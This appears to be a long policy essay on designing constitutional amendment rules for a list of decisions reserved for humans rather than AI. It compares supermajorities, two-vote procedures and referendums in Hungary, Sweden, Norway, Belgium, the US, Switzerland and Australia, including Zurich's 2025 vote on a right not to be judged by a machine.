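Tisza says it wants to restore the rule of law, and many of Fidesz's critics would welcome much of what it has done. But as in 2011, one party changed the constitution while its main opponent stayed away, and the two-thirds rule did not require anyone to compromise.

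Tisza also says it wants to make such majorities rarer. It plans a more proportional electoral law within eighteen months to two years of the new constitution (Tüske, *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*, 2026). Its stated aim is to remove the risk of one party holding a constitutional majority (HNonline.sk, *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, 2026). Fidesz held one for 14 years in all (Teraz.sk, *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente*, 2026). Tisza also intends to cut the number of cardinal laws sharply, so that future governments can govern with ordinary majorities. These were still plans in July 2026, and their order suits Tisza, which would write the new constitution before giving up the advantage that lets it do so alone.

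### The threshold depends on the electoral system

A legislative threshold counts seats, and electoral systems turn votes into seats at very different rates.

| Election | Winner's share of the vote | Winner's share of the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary 1994 (two-party coalition) | 52.7% | 72.0% |
| Hungary 2010 | 52.7% | 68.1% |
| Hungary 2014 | 44.9% | 66.8% |
| United Kingdom 2024 | 33.7% | 63.2% |

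In a country with strictly proportional elections, two thirds of the seats represent about two thirds of the votes, so a two-thirds rule normally forces several parties to agree. Under other electoral systems, one party can reach the threshold alone. In Hungary, Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2014 with less than half of the vote, under an electoral law it had rewritten. In Britain, Labour won a third of the vote in 2024, and a three-fifths rule would have let it change a reserved list alone. California already reserves some decisions for humans, but a two-thirds rule there would not have given Republicans a veto after the 2024 election, when Democrats held 60 of the 80 seats in the State Assembly and 30 of the 40 in the Senate.

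How strict a threshold is depends on how easily one party can reach it alone. Before choosing one, a drafter should check how often a single party has reached it in past elections, and how often one would have with a few more points of the vote. If the answer is "fairly often", raising the threshold is a poor remedy. A dominant party could still reach the higher figure after a very good election, and the rest of the time a smaller minority could block changes to the list.

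A better remedy is to count something other than seats, as the Council of the EU does by counting population as well as states. A national rule could require that the parties supporting a change together won two thirds of the vote at the last election. Fidesz in 2010 and Labour in 2024 would both have failed that test. The rule could instead require some votes from outside the governing parties, but a large party might get round that by running a satellite party. Fidesz already had such a partner in the Christian Democrats, a formally separate party that stood on a joint list with it.

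## What do repeated votes and waiting periods add?

Fidesz replaced Hungary's constitution a year after winning one election. A multi-step amendment rule is meant to make that harder. A high threshold requires many legislators to support a change on one day, and repeated votes also test whether that support lasts and, if different bodies vote, whether they agree.

If Hungary had required a second two-thirds vote after the next election, the constitution of April 2011 and the amendments that took powers away from the Constitutional Court would have had to wait until after April 2014. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats again that year, so the changes would probably have passed, but the court would have kept its full powers until then. Fidesz could still have rewritten the electoral law before the election, because that took only one two-thirds vote. An election between the two votes protects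 little if the party that wants the change can also rewrite the election rules.

### When does a second vote add protection?

Suppose a proposal has a 0.6 chance of passing any one vote. If the votes are independent, its chance of passing two is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and its chance of passing three is 0.216. If the same people vote for the same reasons each time, whatever passed once will pass again, and the chance stays near 0.6 however many votes the rule requires. Most real cases fall in between. If the second vote has a 0.5 chance of simply repeating the first result and is otherwise independent, the chance of passing both is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.48.

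Repeated votes can also separate proposals that have equal support at the first vote. Two proposals to open a decision to AI might each have a 0.9 chance of passing today. The first rests on settled opinion and will have the same chance in two years, while the second rests on enthusiasm for a newly released system and its chance will drop to 0.3. If a proposal must pass both votes, two years apart, the first succeeds 81 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. A higher threshold at a single vote could not separate them, because they start with the same support.

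Extra steps therefore protect a list only to the extent that they bring in different people or new information. Four constitutions include steps meant to do this, each in a different way.

| Country | First step | In between | Final step | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (until April 2027) | Majority of votes cast | Election | Majority of votes cast, on the same text | 89 amending laws from 1975 to early 2023 |
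| Norway | A member tables a proposal | Election | Two thirds of votes, with two thirds of members present | About 150 amending acts since 1814 |
| Belgium | Both houses and the king list the articles to reopen | Automatic dissolution and election | Two thirds of votes in each house, with two thirds of members present | 15 declarations from 1831 to 2010 |
| United States | Two thirds of both houses of Congress | No fixed wait | 38 of the 50 states | 27 amendments since 1789 |

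The counts in the last column measure different things, so they do not rank the countries.

### Sweden: the same text twice

*The Instrument of Government* (2024) requires Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, to pass any change to a fundamental law twice, in identical wording, with a general election between the two votes. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), the purpose is to leave time for reflection. A third of the Riksdag's 349 members can also force a referendum on a pending change, but no such referendum has taken place.

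In Sweden, the second vote has almost never stopped a constitutional amendment. *Förstärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2023), the report of the all-party 2020 års grundlagskommitté, examined every amendment since 1975. It found no sign that the Riksdag had ever voted down, at either stage, a change that its Committee on the Constitution had recommended. About half of the amending laws passed both stages by acclamation.

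Having to win again after an election gives sponsors a reason to find allies before they start, even if the second vote looks like a formality on those figures. In 40 of 44 recorded votes on the Instrument of Government, at least three quarters of those voting were in favour, although the rule required only half. In *Political Consensus in the Balance*, Ruotsi (2025) describes a custom behind those margins, under which governments did not pursue constitutional reforms that either the Social Democrats or the Moderates opposed. The voting record doesn't show whether the two-vote rule encouraged this custom or Swedish politicians simply prefer consensus.

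The interval has occasionally given the Riksdag time to reconsider. A proposal must normally reach the Riksdag nine months before the election, and the Committee on the Constitution can waive this rule only if five sixths of its members agree. It has done so twice, including in 1994 for a change on child pornography, against the advice of the senior judges who review draft laws. 2020 års grundlagskommitté notes that in the 1997–98 session the Riksdag rejected a pending proposal on the same subject and started again with a different one.

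Seven changes were awaiting their second vote when the September 2026 election was held. The new parliament could only adopt or reject each one (Riksdag, 2026), so it could not fix any flaw found since the first vote. It approved three on 4 November (Karpmyr, 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*) and, on 11 November, all the others it voted on that day (Johansson, 2026, *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*).

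The time between the two votes varied widely. A change to the rules for dismissing parliamentary ombudsmen passed its first vote in June 2023 and its second 41 months later. A package on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association passed its first vote on 20 May 2026 and its second on 11 November, less than six months later, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The election calendar produced this difference, not a judgment about how much reflection each change needed.

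One of the changes makes the constitution harder to amend. From 1 April 2027, the first vote will need at least half of all members and the second two thirds, or 233, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). The first vote will also normally have to take place at least four months before the election, a deadline the abortion package would have missed by a week.

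Every party backed this reform in the 2023 inquiry, but by May 2025 the Sweden Democrats, then the second-largest party, had turned against it. Ruotsi reports that they argued the threshold could block urgent changes, and pointed to proposals on criminal organisations and on revoking citizenship. Both proposals passed in 2026 under the old rule. The Sweden Democrats voted against the new rule in November, but other parties cast at least 243 votes for it. The two-thirds rule therefore had the level of support it will require for later amendments, the kind of consensus McGinnis and Rappaport want behind a protected text.

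### Norway: one parliament proposes and the next decides

Norway's parliament, the 169-seat Storting, votes only once on a constitutional amendment. A member must table the amendment in the first three years of a four-year term, and the next Storting votes on it in its own first three years. The Storting's *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution* (2026) gives the required majority as two thirds, with at least two thirds of the members present and voting. That means 113 votes if everyone attends, but at the minimum attendance of 113 members, 76 votes are enough, or 45 per cent of the chamber.

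The wait lasts from about one year to nearly seven, depending on when in the term the proposal arrives. Norway has no early elections that could shorten it. Because a single member can start the process, the first step stops few proposals, and most rejections happen in the second Storting. On 3 February 2026, the Storting considered four proposals, including one to replace the monarchy with a republic, and adopted none. In May 2020, it passed four, according to the Storting's *Amendments to the Constitution*.

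This design is attractive for a reserved list because anyone with one ally in parliament can put an addition on the agenda, and everyone affected then has at least a year's notice of the exact proposal. That includes AI developers, who can use the time to organise against it.

### Belgium: an election about something else

Under Article 195 of Belgium's constitution, a majority in each house, and the king acting with a minister, must first issue a declaration listing the articles they want to reopen. Behrendt (2012) explains in *The process of constitutional amendment in Belgium* that publishing the declaration automatically dissolves parliament and that an election must take place within 40 days. The new houses may then change the listed articles by two thirds of the votes, with two thirds of the members present.

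The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, reviewed the reasons for this design in 2012. Its *Opinion on the Revision of the Constitution* lists time for proposals to mature, a chance for voters to give an indirect verdict, and a decision by newly elected legislators. Scholars supplied these reasons later, and the *Opinion* also notes that the founders of 1831 hardly discussed the dissolution.

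Contrary to the theory, planned amendments have little or no influence on Belgian election campaigns. The Commission's *Opinion on the Revision of the Constitution* calls the idea of a public debate about them a "legal fiction". Politicians have instead used declarations to choose a convenient election date. According to Behrendt, they have also made the lists of articles to reopen longer and longer, because each article is something to bargain with. So although a Belgian election brings in different people, they arrive with little new information about the amendments. An election fought over taxes and hospitals would probably provide just as little information about whether AI should decide asylum claims.

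Belgium's record also shows that a procedure alone explains little about how often or how quickly a constitution changes. Parliament amended the constitution in two periods between 1831 and 1966 and in four more between 1967 and 1994, as the country divided power between its language communities. The amendment procedure in Article 195 stayed the same throughout. The first amendment took about sixteen months from declaration to adoption, in 1892 and 1893, but the declarations of 1953 and 1958 led to no amendment. Politicians also put most of the new state structure into "special laws", which need a two-thirds majority in both houses but no election. Legislators who find a procedure too slow may thus put important rules in laws it doesn't cover.

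### Belgium's 2012 workaround

In 2012 Belgian politicians suspended the steps altogether. The parties had needed more than 540 days to form a government after the June 2010 election, and had agreed on a large reform of the state during that time. The reform required changes to articles that the declaration of May 2010 had left closed, so under the normal procedure they would have had to dissolve parliament again.

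The declaration had, however, opened Article 195 itself to revision. La Chambre's *Révision de l'article 195 de la Constitution* records a proposal by eight members of the lower house to revise that article alone. Parliament passed it in March 2012, keeping the old procedure but adding a transitional provision that applies only to the houses elected on 13 June 2010. The provision, which is still in Belgium's *Constitution*, allowed those houses to revise a further list of articles by a two-thirds majority without an election.

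The *Opinion on the Revision of the Constitution* records that critics replied that spreading a revision over two parliaments was "a democratic minimum" and accused the supporters of authoritarian tendencies. The workaround removed the election, but supporters still needed two thirds in both houses. Belgian voters may have lost little in practice, because they had rarely used elections to judge amendments. But the precedent matters for a reserved list, because politicians removed the protection before making the changes it restricted, as Fidesz did with Hungary's four-fifths clause. A simple safeguard would be for changes to the amendment rule to take effect only after the next election.

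### The United States: agreement between different bodies

Article V of the US Constitution relies on different bodies, Congress and then the states, rather than an election. Two thirds of the states can also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but no such convention has ever met.

Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states, and the states have ratified 27. So roughly one in six failed at the second step, where Swedish amendments almost never fail. State legislators answer to different voters from members of Congress, and a second vote by a different group should produce more rejections. But the American process also has a much higher threshold, so the difference in who votes can't explain all of the extra rejections.

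Ratification can be fast. In 1971 the states took about 100 days to approve the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18. The other successful amendments each took less than four years, except the Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay, which Congress proposed in 1789 and the states finished ratifying in 1992.

That amendment shows that Article V does not really test whether support lasts, because approvals accumulate and a vote from 1789 still counted two centuries later. The Equal Rights Amendment, by contrast, won early support that then faded. Thirty-three states ratified it within two years of Congress passing it in 1972, but only two more did so before the 1982 deadline, and five voted to withdraw their approval, with disputed legal effect. Another three ratified between 2017 and 2020. If several bodies had to approve a change to a reserved list, the rule should set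 a deadline of a year or two. Otherwise a legislature's approval of AI sentencing in 2026 might help open that decision to AI in 2040, when both the systems and the legislators would be different.

### How slow is too slow?

The main objection to these delays is that AI capabilities change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs simulated company networks that AI agents try to break into. In April 2026 a model beat its small, weakly defended network for the first time. Less than eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run, though that network had no active defenders.

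Sweden's fastest change of 2026 would have fitted into that period, but most would not have. A constitutional proposal that starts in Sweden in December 2026 must wait until after the September 2030 election, unless the government calls an early one, which last happened in 1958. A Norwegian proposal submitted the same month could not come to a vote before the autumn of 2029. The Riksdag first voted on its ombudsman rules in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 was released.

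A waiting period before an addition takes effect lets AI keep doing what the addition would prohibit. The EU went from proposal to published law in eight months when it banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. If the AI Act had required a second vote after the next European election, in 2029, the ban would have arrived about three years later. Delay can also weaken the proposal. Suppose a parliament votes to close dismissals to AI but must confirm the decision three years later. Employers who buy dismissal software during the wait will have contracts to protect by the second vote, and fewer human managers to handle dismissals.

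A long wait can also do harm when the proposal is to remove a decision from the list. Suppose a country requires a human to approve any shutdown of a hospital's computer network, and in April 2026 its parliament voted to let an AI system order a shutdown during an attack. By December, legislators would have known far more about what attackers with AI could do, and the case for responding within seconds would have looked stronger, so a short wait would have improved their decision. But if they had to wait until 2030, hospitals would spend four years under a rule that most legislators might already consider dangerous.

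### When delay is the purpose

Defenders of slow procedures reply that the delay is meant to catch mistakes before they become permanent. Let *c* be the yearly loss from keeping a decision closed when it ought to be open, *T* the wait in years, *L* the loss from opening it by mistake, and *q* the chance that the wait exposes such a mistake in time. Waiting is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than *cT*. With a three-year wait, a yearly loss of 2 units and a loss of 40 from a permanent mistake, waiting is worthwhile when *q* is above 15 per cent. If the legislature could reverse the mistake after a year, at a total loss of 5, no value of *q* would justify waiting three years.

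Removing a type of decision from the list is hard to undo when the decisions themselves are permanent, as when a defendant has already served a sentence that a human judge would not have imposed. It is also hard to undo when the people who used to make the decisions have left. A benefits agency that dismisses its 2,000 caseworkers can't rehire them the week after parliament changes its mind. Letting AI approve market stall permits carries much less of this risk, so a long procedure would mostly waste time.

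Fast progress increases the good lost by waiting, because a more capable system could do more if the decision were open. It also raises *q*, because a year now brings much more evidence about AI than a year did in 2015. But the extra evidence helps only if legislators can act on it, and Sweden's rule only lets them accept or reject a text from before the election. A better rule for a reserved list would require a published trial of the AI system between the votes and allow amendments that narrow the change.

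The wait also need not depend on elections. Bulgaria's parliament can pass most constitutional amendments by three quarters of its members in three votes on different days. If a proposal wins between two thirds and three quarters, its sponsors can bring it back after two to five months, when two thirds is enough. Finland normally requires an election between the votes, but its parliament can skip it if five sixths of those voting declare the matter urgent. Estonia allows an urgent amendment by four fifths of all members. 2020 års grundlagskommitté describes these rules, which let proposals with overwhelming support move quickly and make narrower majorities wait. They would have offered some protection even in Hungary, where Fidesz and its ally won 68 per cent of seats in 2010, too few for either the Finnish or the Estonian urgent route.

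## What happens when voters decide by referendum?

Supermajorities and repeated votes let politicians control the reserved list, some of whom may want to open benefit decisions to AI because it would save their government money. In a referendum, voters can reject a change that most of the legislature supports. In some places, citizens can also propose a change that the legislature opposes.

The closest any electorate has come to voting on such a list was in November 2025, when voters in the Swiss canton of Zurich rejected adding a right not to be judged by a machine to the cantonal constitution. That result is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because of how Swiss referendums work.

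### Who calls the vote, and what counts as approval?

A referendum is compulsory if the law requires one for a certain kind of change, and optional if it is held only when somebody demands it. In Zurich every change to the cantonal constitution goes to the voters. An ordinary law usually doesn't, but a quarter of the cantonal parliament, 45 of its 180 members, can force a vote on one, as easyvote's *Änderung Energiegesetz* (2025) explains.

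Some cantons require a referendum on a change to a law when too few members of parliament support it. Basel-Landschaft requires one unless four fifths of parliament approve the change, and Solothurn has a similar rule with a two-thirds threshold. The University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) reports that Basel-Landschaft's parliament voted 53 to 22 to cut supplementary benefits for people with savings. This fell short of four fifths, so the cut went to a referendum, where 55 per cent of voters rejected it. Under this rule a minority in parliament can only send a proposal to the voters, so it cannot block the proposal or extract large concessions in return for its support.

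A popular initiative could add a decision to the reserved list even if no party in parliament wanted it. In Switzerland, parliament can respond by putting a counter-proposal, usually a milder one, on the same ballot. Voters can approve both, and they also answer a tie-break question on which should take effect if both pass.

Many countries also require a minimum turnout, so that a small group of enthusiasts can't change the law while everyone else stays at home. But opponents can then win by not voting. Suppose 45 voters in 100 support a proposal, 20 oppose it, and the minimum turnout is 50 per cent. If everyone with an opinion votes, the proposal wins by 45 to 20. If the opponents stay away, turnout is 45 per cent and the proposal fails. Italy has a 50 per cent minimum for referendums that repeal laws. In June 2025, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station without taking a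 ballot paper. Turnout was about 30 per cent and all five proposals failed.

Denmark avoids this problem by applying its threshold only to votes in favour. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of those voting, and its supporters must make up at least 40 per cent of the electorate, so opponents gain nothing by abstaining. But this threshold can be hard to meet. In 1939, when it was 45 per cent, nearly 92 per cent of those who voted approved a new constitution, and it failed because they made up only 44.5 per cent of the electorate.

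### Australia's double majority

Federal countries sometimes require a double majority, meaning a majority of all voters and a majority in most regions. In Australia, a constitutional amendment must first pass parliament, then win a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states. Three states can therefore block a change, and bare majorities in the three smallest (Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia) amount to about a tenth of the national electorate.

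Australians have voted on 45 proposed constitutional amendments since 1906 and approved eight, most recently in 1977. In October 2023 about 60 per cent voted against creating an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander body to advise parliament, and the proposal lost in every state.

The state requirement alone blocked only five of the 37 defeated proposals. The other 32 did not win a national majority. The most popular of the five, a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament at the same time, won 62 per cent of the vote but lost in three states.

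Switzerland requires a double majority of voters and cantons for federal constitutional amendments, yet Swiss voters have approved about three quarters of those proposed by parliament. So a double majority does not by itself produce a record like Australia's. Political agreement probably matters more. No major party opposed any of the eight successful Australian amendments, while the Swiss government is a permanent coalition of the largest parties and usually settles its disagreements before the vote.

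The regional requirement can still decide a close vote. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of Swiss voters supported an initiative to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted against it. The case for a regional veto is weak for a reserved list. Such a veto protects regions from being outvoted on matters that affect them differently, but a defendant in Tasmania has much the same interest in a human judge as a defendant in Sydney.

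### Zurich votes on being judged by a machine

The Zurich initiative came from the Pirate Party, a small party that campaigns for privacy and digital rights. The party needed 6,000 signatures and collected more than 9,800 valid ones between February and August 2024. It proposed a basic right to "digital integrity" and six narrower rights. Under the basic right, the constitution would protect a person's digital existence as it protects body and mind.

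Parliament's committee thought the idea had merit but found the wording too absolute. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden vom 11. April 2025* (2025) sets out both texts.

| Subject | Initiative | Counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Machine judgment | A right not to be judged by a machine | As a rule, a natural person and not an algorithm alone makes decisions that restrict constitutional rights |
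| Offline access | A right to an offline life | A right to use state services by non-digital means, with exceptions set by law |
| Surveillance | A right not to be monitored, measured and analysed | A right in principle not to be permanently monitored, measured and analysed |
| Security | A right to information security | The same |
| Old data | A right to be forgotten | No equivalent |
| Consent | Protection against use of data about one's digital life without consent | No equivalent, but the canton must uphold basic rights in the digital sphere |

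Both texts were general instructions, so if either had passed, the canton would still have had to draft the constitutional wording. Both could bind only the canton and its municipalities, because federal law governs how private companies handle data. An employer or insurer in Zurich could have continued to let software make any decision that federal law allowed.

The initiative's sponsors argued that the existing list of basic rights came from an age of pen, paper and printing press, and warned that AI allowed new kinds of surveillance, such as face recognition and social scoring. Supporters of the counter-proposal spoke more directly about machine decisions in the debate of 12 May 2025, recorded in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025). Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens said that a human should make the final decision because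 nobody could follow how an algorithm had reached its own. Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, said that as far as she knew no authority in Zurich left such decisions entirely to algorithms, but that legislators should draw the line anyway. Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals pointed out that the government had already named child protection and criminal prosecution as areas where AI had great potential.

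The cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) opposed both texts. In its *Antrag des Regierungsrates vom 11. Dezember 2024* (2024), it argued that existing rights were sufficient and that the initiative would raise false hopes about private companies. Most of its detailed objections concerned the other five rights. It argued that an unlimited right to an offline life would force universities to offer course registration on paper, and that a right not to be measured might require a new statute for recording civil servants' working hours. If the state could use data only with consent, it would struggle to assess taxes. Jacqueline Fehr, the responsible minister, added in parliament that a strict right to be forgotten would have destroyed the files that later let historians document how Swiss authorities had forcibly placed people in institutions.

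The government was much less hostile to the demand on machine judgment. It read the demand narrowly, as covering only decisions that affect basic rights and that no human assesses. It said a planned public register of the algorithms used by authorities would lay the groundwork for this right. But a register is much weaker than reserving decisions for humans, because it lets people look up which system decided their case without preventing the system from deciding it.

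The committee rejected the initiative unanimously and adopted the counter-proposal by 8 votes to 7. The full parliament voted 170 to 5 against the initiative and 100 to 75 for the counter-proposal. The Swiss People's Party and the Radical-Liberals, both on the right, opposed both texts and said the matter belonged at the federal level. The small left-wing Alternative List was the only party whose speaker backed both.

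On 30 November, 74.61 per cent of voters rejected the initiative and 55.63 per cent rejected the counter-proposal. Turnout was about 46 per cent. On the tie-break question, 72.06 per cent favoured the counter-proposal, which means many people who voted against the counter-proposal still preferred it to the initiative.

Several legislators had expected the opposite, based on the results in two other cantons. Krähenmann told the right-wing parties they were heading for a crushing defeat, and Tina Deplazes of the Centre party said a majority would support the cause.

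### Why did Geneva and Neuchâtel say yes?

Over 90 per cent of voters approved a digital integrity amendment in Geneva in June 2023 and in Neuchâtel in November 2024. In Neuchâtel the count was 40,817 to 3,789, according to the Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel, with a turnout of 32.8 per cent. Supporters therefore made up at most about 30 per cent of the electorate, and the Neuchâtel amendment would have failed under either Italy's minimum turnout or Denmark's 40 per cent rule.

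Neither Geneva nor Neuchâtel voted on machine judgment. Geneva's article, in the Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), covers misuse of data, security, the right to an offline life and the right to be forgotten. Neuchâtel's is similar. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, Zurich's version added protection against machine judgment, tracking and analysis.

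The narrower wording may have contributed to the huge majorities, but it can't fully explain them. Zurich's counter-proposal lost even though it was milder than Geneva's article in two respects, allowing exceptions to offline access and leaving out the right to be forgotten.

The other difference is that politicians in Geneva and Neuchâtel mostly agreed. Both amendments came from parliament rather than a signature campaign. Neuchâtel's parliament approved its text by 66 votes to 29 with 3 abstentions, and only one small party, the Federal Democratic Union, recommended a No, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024). The cantonal government said it shared the concern behind the amendment. In Zurich, the government and two of the largest parties recommended a double No. Fehr presented the government's case, although her own party, the Social Democrats,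 supported the counter-proposal.

### What Zurich can and cannot tell us

Voters in Zurich had to accept or reject the right not to be judged by a machine together with five other rights. Suppose that each of the six rights has 12 strong opponents among 100 voters, that these are different people each time, and that anyone who strongly opposes one right votes No to all six. Each right would win 88 per cent of the vote on its own, but the package would get only 28 per cent. In the actual vote, about 25 per cent were in favour. Zurich's voters may not have thought this way, but the result is compatible with very strong support for human decisions as well as with very little.

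Mäder thought that the length of the list had hurt the initiative. The counter-proposal did 19 percentage points better, but it differed from the initiative in so many ways that nobody can say which change gained the extra support. It also bundled several rights together, and its clause on algorithms applied only "as a rule".

On the same day, Zurich's voters narrowly approved more money for housing and, by a wider margin, a law that stops the cities of Zurich and Winterthur from lowering speed limits on main roads. Both national initiatives on the ballot also lost heavily, one of them with only 15.9 per cent in favour according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026). But the digital texts lost for a more specific reason than a general mood of refusal, which may have been cost, the government's warning about false promises, or a belief that existing law was enough.

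The vote is better evidence about procedure. A popular initiative put machine judgment on the ballot within two years, even though the government had not wanted any amendment. The counter-proposal had a 57 per cent majority in parliament but did not win a majority of voters.

### Swiss voters and reproductive medicine

The Zurich referendum was a single vote on a broad text. Swiss voters have also set and loosened narrow limits on reproductive medicine, in four national votes over 24 years.

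| Date | Proposal | Voters in favour | Cantonal votes in favour, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1992 | Constitutional limits on reproductive and genetic technology | 73.8% | 22 |
| 12 March 2000 | Ban on in vitro fertilisation and on donated sperm | 28.2% | 0 |
| 14 June 2015 | Loosen the constitutional limit on creating embryos | 61.9% | 18.5 |
| 5 June 2016 | Law allowing genetic tests on embryos | 62.4% | Not required |

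The process began when the consumer magazine *Beobachter* launched a popular initiative. Parliament wrote a counter-proposal, the magazine's committee withdrew its text, and voters approved parliament's version in 1992. The new constitutional article banned surrogate motherhood, embryo donation and changes to the genes of human embryos. It permitted in vitro fertilisation under certain conditions, including that doctors develop only as many embryos as they could implant immediately. A 1998 statute then banned genetic tests on embryos before implantation.

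In 2000, opponents of in vitro fertilisation proposed banning it, and every canton voted No. The same electorate had accepted a set of limits on the technology eight years earlier.

Loosening the rules took longer. In 2005 parliament asked the government to allow tests on embryos for couples who might pass on a serious disease. Proper testing required more embryos than doctors could implant at once, so the constitution had to change. Opponents, including the Evangelical People's Party and some disability organisations, feared that couples would start selecting children and that society would value disabled people less. In 2015 voters approved a clause allowing as many embryos as the treatment requires. Opponents then collected signatures to force a referendum on the law that set out the details, and lost again in 2016. The law took effect in September 2017, twelve years after parliament's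 request.

This record should reassure anyone who worries that voters would either ban everything or approve everything. It also shows the value of voting in two stages. In 2015 voters decided whether the constitution would permit the tests in practice, and in 2016 they decided who could have them and under what conditions. Voters could similarly decide first whether to open asylum decisions to AI at all, and later whether to accept a particular law with its safeguards.

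Part of the evidence applies less well to AI. These were mostly bans on medical practices, not decisions reserved for humans. The technology changed slowly enough for a twelve-year debate to remain relevant, and Swiss citizens have unusually frequent practice because they vote on national questions up to four times a year.

### Do voters know enough?

Few voters will read a law on automated benefit decisions, let alone the technical evidence on error rates. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia tested whether they need to, using five rival initiatives on insurance reform that Californians voted on in November 1988. Most were long and technical. Insurers backed some, trial lawyers backed another, and consumer activists backed Proposition 103, which ordered a cut in premiums. The campaigns cost about $80 million in total.

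Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked how they had voted, tested what they knew about the initiatives' contents, and asked whether they knew which side the insurance industry was on. He then compared voters who knew the details, those who knew few details but knew the industry's position, and those who knew neither.

The voters who knew only the industry's position voted much like those who knew the details, while those who knew neither voted differently. A driver who wants cheaper insurance and learns that insurers support a proposal can guess that it won't cut her premium much. Proposition 103 was the only one of the five proposals to pass, with 51 per cent of the vote.

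The study has limits that later summaries often omit. It covered one county and one unusually prominent campaign, in which voters could easily find out what the industry wanted. Because it was a survey rather than an experiment, the people who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in other ways, though Lupia adjusted for several such differences. Most importantly, it compared uninformed voters with informed ones but did not establish that the informed voters had chosen what was best for them.

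In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (2010), Craig Burnett, Elizabeth Garrett and Mathew McCubbins examined a California initiative on renewable energy. As in Lupia's study, voters who could recall an endorsement voted much like those who knew basic facts about the measure. But neither kind of knowledge reliably led people to vote in line with the policies they said they wanted.

In experiments with mock election campaigns, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk (2001) similarly found that shortcuts helped people who knew a lot about politics to pick the candidate who suited them, but tended to mislead people who knew little. Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), used survey data from six US presidential elections to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed. The average gap between voters' actual and fully informed choices was about ten percentage points. Many individual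 errors cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate.

Shortcuts work, then, when a voter knows who supports a proposal and what that supporter stands to gain. AI makes both harder to know. An AI developer might support one reservation because it burdens a rival and oppose another because it would reduce its own sales, and campaign money or AI-written persuasion can hide who is behind an argument. Zurich had no obvious counterpart to the insurers, and the party recommendations available to voters conflicted with a minister's.

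### Voters deciding about other people

Another worry is that many reserved decisions protect people who are few or who have no vote. Asylum seekers, for example, have a strong interest in who decides their claims but could not vote in a referendum on it. Swiss voters have also been reluctant to extend political rights to foreigners. The University of Fribourg lists votes on the question in eight cantons between 2013 and September 2025, and only Jura voted yes.

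*Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner, 2019) provides strong evidence that deciding by referendum can change the outcome. Many Swiss municipalities used to let citizens vote on individual citizenship applications. After court rulings in 2003, a large number handed these decisions to elected politicians, and naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent. Part of the reason seems to be that politicians had to justify a refusal, which the applicant could then challenge, while voters didn't have to give reasons.

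A referendum on the reserved list would set a general rule rather than judge a named person, so the effect would probably be smaller. But voters could well keep human judges for criminal trials, which they can imagine facing themselves, and hand asylum or benefit claims to AI because other people would suffer from the mistakes.

### Who controls the question?

A referendum is most vulnerable to capture through its agenda, because somebody has to write the question, decide what goes into it and choose the date. It is harder to capture through its membership, since nobody can pack an electorate as Fidesz packed Hungary's Constitutional Court.

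Small differences in wording can push people towards an answer. For the 2014 referendum, the Scottish government originally planned to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The UK's Electoral Commission tested the question on members of the public, concluded that "Do you agree" encouraged a Yes, and recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" instead, which the Scottish government accepted. A question about a reserved list leaves more room for manipulation. A government could describe the same law by asking whether authorities should be allowed to use modern tools to shorten waiting times for benefits, or by asking whether software should be allowed to refuse someone's benefits without any human deciding.

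Bundling can help a proposal pass as well as defeat it. In Zurich, a popular right may have failed because it was bundled with less popular ones. In 2020 Russia's government put about 200 constitutional changes to a single Yes or No vote. They included a guarantee that pensions would rise with inflation and a clause that let Vladimir Putin stand for two more terms. Officially, 78 per cent voted in favour. A government that wanted to open benefit decisions to AI could similarly combine that change with an increase in benefits.

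Swiss law tries to prevent this by requiring each initiative to keep to one subject. Zurich's government checked the digital integrity initiative against that rule and found that it complied, even though it contained six different rights. A single-subject rule is therefore too loose for a reserved list. Requiring a separate vote on each kind of decision would be safer. In the canton of Valais, voters never voted separately on a right to digital integrity, because it was part of an entirely new constitution, which they rejected in March 2024.

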